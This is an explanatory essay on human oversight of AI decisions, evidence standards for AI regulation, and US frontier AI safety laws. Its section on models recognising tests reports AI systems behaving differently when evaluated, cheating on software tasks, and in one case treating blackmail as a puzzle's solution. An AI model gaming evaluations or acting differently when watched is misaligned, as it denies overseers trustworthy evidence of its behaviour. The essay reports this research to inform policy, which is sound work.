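When a physician had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, the AI's sources made a large difference. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, but the wide gap suggests that people judge a wrong answer partly by how well supported it looks.

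In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested which errors people catch by asking 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors in which digits were wrong, about 77 per cent of those in which the figure came from the wrong row or year, and only 31 per cent of those they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules. In one table the figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules, and only 21 per cent accepted it. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who viewed it favourably, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

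Wrong AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. No patient's care depended on the ratings, and a real product would be wrong far less often, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

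An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment in the same review, ten British breast-screening readers found 71 per cent of a set of cancers by themselves, but 39 per cent with help from an AI that missed all of those cancers.

An experiment by European Commission researchers suggests that oversight is no better at stopping discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests before fairness, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

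Other results are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of an AI's responses. The doctors usually identified these, and doctor and AI together made fewer errors overall. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. They abandoned a correct estimate after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent. That is much less than the radiologists' figures might suggest, though the percentage covers all assessments, including those where the advice was right. The advice led them to correct a wrong estimate in fewer assessments, 29.

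### Why the Swedish mammography trial went better

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of about 106,000 women, randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

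Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a rate more than 20 per cent higher with AI, which was its main purpose. According to Sánchez, the radiologists using AI also had 44 per cent less reading to do.

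The trial's results differ from those of the other experiments partly because it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone, and most experiments find a gain in that comparison. The trial didn't test the software alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software's results.

The form of the advice probably mattered as well. The software marked a spot on an image, and a radiologist could check it by looking. In the experiment with 27 radiologists, the supposed AI gave a complete rating of the mammogram, and checking that takes about as much work as rating the image from scratch. Sánchez hypothesises that AI helps most where its advice is easy to check. A comparison within one specialty supports this, although the planted errors in the smaller experiment could also explain much of the difference.

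The Swedish programme also rationed human attention, assigning two readers to the mammograms most likely to show cancer and one to the rest, much as the welfare office sent its caseworker only the doubtful claims. Women in the AI group got better results with fewer human readings, which suggests that having more people review each decision does not necessarily make a system safer.

The radiologists could see the software's marks, so they weren't judging independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as a third reader and both radiologists worked without seeing its results. A high enough AI risk score sent the mammogram to a joint discussion, even when neither radiologist had seen anything. This also did better than two radiologists alone. Independent judgement can therefore produce good results in screening,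 but it apparently isn't necessary.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks oversight policies have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They follow wrong advice, override right advice, and often don't notice how much the machine has influenced them. The second follows from the first. If oversight doesn't make a system safe but everyone believes it does, requiring oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt bad systems.

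Green's best example is a Wisconsin criminal case, *State v. Loomis*. The sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's Supreme Court worried about the program's errors and due process, but allowed its use because judges kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because, it said, the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that courts have no reason to use a score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court's worries remain if it is.

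Oversight can also shift blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed the officers. But the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and his colleagues had chosen to use it.

Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for a given decision. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it would have to show by experiment that the oversight works, testing ordinary people first and then the staff who would do the job. Until there is evidence that the oversight works, everyone should assume it doesn't. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would have to keep monitoring after the plan takes effect. In the welfare example, this would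 move the main safeguard from the caseworker to the council.

Some of the evidence for the first flaw he describes is weaker than it looks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine asked online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. That criticism of the older research is fair, but the skin specialists and radiologists were also doing tasks close to their own work, and AI errors misled many of them.

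Others accept that human oversight often fails and conclude that the law should require tests of it. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that oversight works in some settings and fails in others, so the AI Act should have required tests. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, adds that if tests show that oversight does not prevent harm, nobody should rely on it. This is close to Green's proposal, but without the public vote. The final text of Article 14 does not require such tests.

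A harder problem for Green is that he would usually leave decisions to people alone until the evidence exists. Suppose caseworkers without AI get 500 of the 10,000 claims wrong. The system with its clumsy reviewer makes 238 errors, which is worse than the system alone but much better than the caseworkers alone. An agency that waited for proof that its reviewers were effective would keep the 500 errors. Green could answer that a trustworthy system should in that case run with little human involvement, which he allows for decisions that need little discretion. But housing claims often depend on circumstances that no form records, and a claimant may reasonably want a person to consider them.

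His second flaw would remain even if reviewers performed perfectly. They would only ensure that a system did its job accurately, and if that job were unjust, their success would make the system harder to oppose. That is a good reason to keep the council's decision separate from the caseworker's, and not to accept evidence about one as an answer to the other.

### What reviewers need

By the formula above, review helps if people catch more errors without overturning many more correct decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists causal power, access to the relevant knowledge and fitting intentions among the conditions for effective review. The experiments suggest that reviewers need authority, time, information, skill and independence, and that their performance needs to be measured.

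A caseworker can't correct the errors she notices unless she has the authority to change the decision. Formal authority isn't always enough, since some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval to override a suggestion but nothing to accept one. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one meant typing in the right figure. They missed more errors but also overturned fewer right answers, and their overall accuracy didn't fall. A little extra work for an override may therefore do no harm, though a lot probably would.

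The evidence is mixed on whether more time improves human review. In Beck's study, slower participants missed fewer errors but overturned more correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but they made larger mistakes. There must still be a minimum review time, because nobody can check a housing claim without reading it.

The caseworker's information matters most when the system lacks it. If she sees only the data the system used, she is repeating its work, and she will tend to make things worse when the system is better at that work. If she also knows from a letter that the claimant's lodger has moved out, she can correct an error the system could not have avoided. This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they warn that their analysis doesn't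 establish cause.

Reviewers need skills that match the system's errors, as the emissions experiment showed, and those skills can fade. Sánchez reports that in four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes over those few months might explain the drop. If using AI did weaken the doctors' skills, an office that relies on its caseworkers to catch errors will need to let them decide some claims without the system.

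Independence means that the reviewer forms her own view and has no stake in agreeing with the machine. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. This is only a partial fix, since the skin specialists also answered first and still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the AI. No change to the screen would fix the separate problem of professionals who put their company's interests first.

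Articles 14 and 26 require trained and capable overseers, but not a count of the errors those overseers catch. An office could make that count by mixing claims with known answers into the caseworker's pile. With 100 known errors, it could easily tell whether she catches 30 per cent or 49. The rate at which she overturns right decisions is harder to measure. Among 500 right decisions, she would overturn about 5 at a rate of 1 per cent and about 3 at 0.6 per cent, too small a difference to rely on. With 5,000, the numbers would be about 50 and 30. The office would have to repeat the test whenever the system changed, because the break-even point depends on the system's error rate as well as her two rates.

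### When AI agents act

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages, changing records and making payments. Suppose the welfare office's agents take 2,000 actions an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the office needs 17 people working without a break. A single reviewer would have 1.8 seconds per action, so her approval would mean nothing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when mentally overloaded.

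The paper also warns that an agent may build on its own error as it acts, evaluates the result and plans its next steps. For example, an agent might misread a claimant's income, update her record, recalculate her benefit and draft a demand for repayment. Every step after the first is correct given the wrong income. A reviewer who checks only the demand will find that it matches the record, and would have to go back to the original payslip to discover the mistake.

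Monitoring with the power to stop handles the volume better, but if the supervisor takes 15 minutes to notice that something is wrong, the agents will have taken 500 more actions before he stops them. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the actions were. He can restore 500 altered records from a backup, but he may never recover 500 payments. Appeals would come later still, and only from people who realised that an agent had made a mistake.

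The office can give its reviewers time to think by letting agents draft and sort freely while requiring human approval for payments above a certain sum and for any demand for repayment. If that leaves 40 actions an hour, one reviewer has a minute and a half for each. None of the experiments above tested people overseeing agents at this pace, so the office would have to measure whether that is enough time.

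## What counts as enough evidence

An evidence standard specifies who must prove the case, what they must prove and how strongly, and who checks the proof. For the chatbot that tells patients how urgent their symptoms are, the developer might have to prove with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 5 per cent of emergencies, and a panel of doctors might check the results.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that developers supply evidence of what a system can do and where it fails, that the organisation using it justify that use in its own setting, and that a designated assessor examine whether the evidence supports the use. Where feasible, the evidence requirements should be set before testing starts so that nobody can relax them after seeing the results. The assessor would consider how severe and reversible the errors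 are, who suffers from them, and what the alternatives are. The paper rejects a universal accuracy threshold.

Evidence can't settle every regulatory question. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) separates what an agency can estimate in advance, what it can learn only by observing a rule in operation, and what is a value judgement. A bigger test would show more precisely how many emergencies the chatbot misses, but whether missing 5 per cent is tolerable is a value judgement.

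### The same results under opposite burdens

Suppose the chatbot misses 8 of 200 test emergencies, or 4 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent. The test therefore can't settle whether the rate is above a limit of 5 per cent, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The chatbot stays off the market if the developer must prove that the rate is within the limit, but stays on sale if the regulator must prove that it is above it.

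The strength of proof required also matters. If the developer only had to show that the chatbot probably met the limit, 8 misses in 200 emergencies would be enough. More data could also help. With 120 misses in 3,000 emergencies, the rate would still be 4 per cent, but the plausible range would shrink to between 3.3 and 4.8 per cent, and the chatbot would pass regardless of who had the burden of proof.

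The burden of proof also affects whether developers want the larger test. They have a reason to pay for it if they must prove safety, but a reason to avoid it if they can keep selling until somebody proves harm. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts aviation, where certifiers assume a system is invalid until its maker shows otherwise, with AI, where people usually assume a deployment is valid until something goes wrong. It recommends the aviation approach for high-stakes AI. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy reports, similarly describes the precautionary principle as shifting the burden of proof to a technology's promoters, who would also have to show that its benefits justify its spread.

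A strict burden of proof on developers causes trouble when the evidence can only come from using the system. Waymo couldn't have shown that its cars crash less often than human drivers until the cars had driven millions of miles.

The burden of proof can be just as hard to meet when it falls on people who challenge AI systems in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) found that they often lose before trial because the evidence they need to justify a request for the company's records is in those records. Making the accuser prove the case is reasonable when both sides can get the facts, but here the company holds most of them. A legislature could shift the burden or give challengers access to the records.

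### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | How a system performs on set tasks | Whether people get similar results in practice |
| Controlled trials | Whether using the system changes what people achieve | Effects too rare for the sample, or the effects of later systems |
| Incident records | Failures in the real world, including ones nobody thought to test for | How common failures are, unless someone also counts the uses |
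| Outside audits | Whether a developer's claims survive a check by people who don't work for it | Anything the auditors lacked the time or access to examine |
| Safety cases | How separate pieces of evidence support the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use | Whether the assumptions are true |

Test scores are easy to produce and repeat, and people often read too much into them. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason.

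Incidents can quickly change a favourable risk assessment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The absence of recorded incidents is much weaker evidence, because it may mean that nobody was looking for them.

Auditors depend on the companies they audit for access. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's unedited reasoning. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR also found that its measure of the model's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, so two honest auditors could report different results from the same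 runs.

A safety case sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them. It can support conclusions that no single test could, but the developer usually writes it and chooses what to include. An outside reader can look for gaps. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, which sets out its argument about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some places. An outside reader should also avoid averaging strong and weak results, because a chatbot that handles strokes very badly is not good enough, even if it handles heart attacks very well.

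### Proving that failures are rare

Suppose a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

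A hundred trials without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 3 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 474,000 in total. If a doctor took five minutes to judge each of the chatbot's answers, 300,000 trials would take 25,000 hours.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched safely nine times before it exploded in 1986. They say this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The 3/*n* rule is too rough for so few trials, but the exact calculation shows that nine safe launches can't rule out a failure rate of 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

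The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a developer rewords each of 1,000 scenarios 300 times, but the scenario rather than the wording determines whether the system fails, the 300,000 trials are worth little more than 1,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. Malicious users search for inputs that make a system fail, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs doesn't limit how often they will succeed.

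A safety case can reduce the number of trials needed by splitting the claim into parts that can be tested separately. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in 320 conversations, and a separate filter misses less than one in 320 pieces of dangerous advice. If the two fail independently, dangerous advice reaches a patient less than once in 102,400 conversations. Each part needs about 960 clean trials, so fewer than 2,000 trials could replace 300,000. But if the filter runs on the same model as the chatbot, it may well miss the chatbot's mistakes, and multiplying the two rates would be wrong. The developer would need separate evidence that the failures are independent.

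### When the system or its use changes

If the developer replaces the model after 200,000 of its 300,000 trials, the new version will have only 100,000. Even if none of them fails, the new version's failure rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000. The developer might argue that the earlier trials still count because the change was small, but that claim needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of both versions on the hardest cases. But if a regulator restarted the count after every update, a developer might delay safety fixes to protect its record.

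Evidence can also go out of date even if the system doesn't change. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, describes sepsis warning models that hospitals introduced before the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic changed the mix of patients and how hospitals tested them, and several models began to underestimate the risk for patients with unusual symptoms. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so a standard accuracy check didn't reveal the problem. In Chakraborty's simulation of this effect, the ranking score stays near 0.83 for a year while the average gap between predicted and actual risk grows from 0.02 to 0.12. The simulation was designed to illustrate the problem, so it can't show how common such drift is. But it shows why regulators should choose measures that would reveal the failures they are concerned about, and keep taking them after approval.

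A new use can have the same effect as a new model. If the developer tested the chatbot on adults describing their own symptoms, and a hospital offers it to parents of small babies, 300,000 clean trials are little help. The hospital would have to show that the chatbot works for babies too.

### How a biology trial aged

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

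Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three of those core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, against 55.3 per cent without it), and they generally got further through the steps of each task. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

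A law might restrict any model that at least doubles a beginner's chance of success. This trial couldn't establish whether the models did so, so neither a regulator nor a developer could use it to prove their case. The tasks turned out to be harder than the researchers had expected, which left the trial too small. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

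The results for computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Both results can be right, because answering a question about a procedure is different from carrying it out. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques. A regulator who had seen only one of the studies would either overestimate or underestimate the risk.

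The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, but by June 2026 METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The trial's estimate of how much AI helps therefore applies to models that most people have stopped using. Its results for people without AI should go out of date more slowly, and its finding that test scores can overstate practical help is still a good reason to run laboratory trials. Hong and colleagues conclude that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

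Repeating the trial for every new model would be slow and expensive. A regulator could instead run the quick computer tests on each model and order a new laboratory trial when the scores rise sharply. That would work only if the scores rise before practical help does, which nobody has established.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, but an AI model might not if it can tell the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, the study measures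 whether models can recognise a test, not how often they think about it unprompted.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it recognises a test, but researchers can't rely on this. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model shows significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always express it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. It may have been worse at recognising tests or have recognised them without saying so.

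Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* found that, contrary to a common assumption, a model that notices a test doesn't always behave better. The behaviour of Google's Gemini varied with how its reasoning interpreted the test. It took fewer unethical actions when its reasoning described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more when its reasoning described it as a puzzle or a simulation. In one case it treated blackmail as the solution to a puzzle. The researchers note that they have not shown that these interpretations caused the behaviour. Still, a model might behave better or worse in a test than in real use, so a regulator can't treat a test result as either the best or the worst behaviour to expect.

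Researchers also disagree about how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing this awareness changed behaviour, sometimes in different directions for different models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested from the written reasoning of openly available models had little effect on their answers.

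*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. The missing assessment would count against release if the developer had to prove the model safe, but would make no difference if the regulator had to prove it dangerous.

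More realistic tests help somewhat. The UK AI Security Institute improved its test environment until models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run in it from real use. When prompted, the models could still recognise alignment tests from the tasks themselves. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment that shows why this might help. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour themselves, whereas an evaluator with a new model would not know.

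### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on severe risks from advanced AI, and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They feared that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They also asked for more research, transparency and monitoring.

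Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard can prevent people from collecting the evidence it demands. Companies decide what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented ones leave no record until they happen. Industry also funds or employs many of the researchers. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation for years, and Casper and colleagues see the same pattern in the debate over AI. They point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties that it didn't disclose.

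The most useful point Casper and colleagues make is that different rules need different amounts of evidence. A substantive rule limits what developers may do, for example by restricting the release of certain models. A process rule governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, and several governments have since passed disclosure laws of this kind.

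They anticipate the objection that process rules are a slippery slope towards stricter ones, and answer that if this happens, it will be because the new information persuaded people. They are less convincing about the burden of these rules, since they call the harm from unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) gives the burden more weight and argues that it should not clearly outweigh the benefit of the information. Information also doesn't guarantee action. The American highway safety agency studied its own rules but apparently didn't use the studies.

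The two sides have since moved closer together. In July 2025, Bommasani and many of the same colleagues published an article in *Science*, described in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). They now warned that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they listed their industry ties. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more to the public, monitor harms, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Casper and colleagues had asked for much the same. Bommasani and colleagues no longer demand a "high evidentiary standard", though they still ask how much risk AI adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines. Casper and colleagues think that estimates of future added risk will always be partly speculative.

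Neither group says how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, but later proposals address parts of this question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) would count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, as well as observed harm. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", a threshold that policymakers and researchers can adjust before they start testing remedies for a suspected harm. An adjustable threshold makes sense because trying out a warning label needs less proof than banning a product.

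*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that a leading AI conference should help scientists reach agreement, but scientists may still disagree. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, found that scientific organisations that examined social media's effects on teenagers' mental health reached different conclusions and recommendations.

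### Should loosening a rule need stronger evidence?

Loosening a rule should arguably require more evidence than tightening it. Developers know what an overly strict rule costs them and can afford to gather evidence against it, but the victims of an overly loose rule may be scattered, and some may never learn that an AI system harmed them. The effects of loosening a rule can also be impossible to reverse, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. And since developers hold most of the evidence, they can choose what to show when they ask for a looser rule.

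The case against unequal standards is that strict rules also do harm, much of it invisible. Nobody can name the patient who would have gone to hospital in time if a chatbot had been available. RAND made a similar argument about people who die on the roads while regulators wait for better driverless cars. Unequal standards may also make rules stricter over time regardless of their merits, because one frightening incident is enough to tighten a rule, while loosening it may take 300,000 clean trials. Regulators' forecasts are also unreliable. GW Regulatory Studies Center cites a review of 13 American environmental rules, which found that companies complied with nearly 70 per cent of them in unexpected ways. The case for a strict rule may therefore have been weak from the start.

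A simple calculation helps to reconcile these arguments. Let *p* be the chance that a system is dangerous, *L* the harm from a loose rule if it is dangerous, and *S* the harm from a strict rule if it is safe. The loose rule does less expected harm when *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *S*, or

*p* < *S* ÷ (*S* + *L*)

If *L* is nine times *S*, the regulator should loosen the rule only when it is more than 90 per cent confident that the system is safe, and should tighten it whenever the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. If *S* is nine times *L*, the regulator should tighten the rule only when the chance of danger is above 90 per cent, and should otherwise loosen it. The second case might apply to a chatbot that serves remote villages with no doctor and that the regulator can switch off within an hour.

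Regulators should therefore require stronger evidence for whichever change would do more harm if it were a mistake. For severe or irreversible risks, that will usually be loosening a rule. A legislature can write this difference into law, and the EU's AI Act has separate conditions for adding uses to its high-risk list and removing them. The regulator still has to estimate *L* and *S*, and developers and victims will disagree about both.

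A high standard of evidence for loosening a rule is also impossible to meet if the rule bans the use that would produce the evidence. For example, if a city banned driverless cars until their makers proved them safe on its streets, no maker could meet the condition. A rule that requires strong evidence before it is loosened must allow some way to collect that evidence, such as supervised trials or limited use.

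## Laws that make developers produce evidence

Developers hold most of the evidence about advanced AI models and have good reasons not to share it. A company that publishes test results may lose customers or be sued, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

Suppose five developers each discover a different flaw in the way they test models. Publishing a flaw would cost the developer $10 million in lost business but save each of the five, including the publisher, $4 million in avoided failures. Each publication would save the group $20 million, but the developer that published would lose $6 million overall, so none of them publishes. If a law makes all five publish, each loses $10 million in business and saves $20 million. The lost business may also shrink, because customers can no longer switch to a rival that has not disclosed a flaw.

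Three American states have passed laws of this kind for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the three a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models there as in the rest of the country.

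### How SB 53 works

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which favoured policies that generate new evidence, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

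Most of the duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, sets up this sequence:

1. The developer publishes a safety framework, its account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
2. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it publishes a transparency report. This summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
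3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company.
4. It reports any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
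5. It may not silence or punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.
6. From January 2027, the office sends the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General does the same for employees' reports.

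The confidential summaries fill a gap in the transparency reports, which are due only when a developer makes a model available to others. Without the summaries, a company could use a powerful model internally for months and tell nobody about the risks. The protection for employees gives the state a way to learn what a company has left out of its reports. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that reporting probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer, which holds the records, must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

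The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including when the developer breaks its own framework. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company the fine can apply to. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lost business, and a hidden incident had a 20 per cent chance of coming to light, the expected fine of at most $200,000 would give the developer little reason to report. But if customers would respond to a cover-up by withdrawing $50 million of business, hiding the incident would cost about $10 million on average, and reporting would be cheaper. The law therefore relies heavily on the chance of discovery, which whistleblowers increase.

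Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines in all three states apply only to large ones.

### What New York and Illinois do differently

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, copy most of this sequence. They differ in these respects:

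| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
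| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Equivalent federal rules | The state may accept them in place of its incident reporting | The same, but the state must receive copies of the reports | Can replace the whole act, but only if they also require audits |
| First yearly state report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Illinois also delays the duty to publish a safety framework until 2028. New York's act has no section protecting whistleblowers, so state officials are less likely to hear from an employee who thinks a report is incomplete.

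How each state's law treats federal rules affects who would receive the evidence. If California accepted a federal reporting scheme, a developer could comply by reporting to federal authorities alone. New York would still get copies, and Illinois would require the federal scheme to include audits. These state laws give up a duty only in exchange for a comparable federal one, but Congress could override them without creating one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so many state AI laws.

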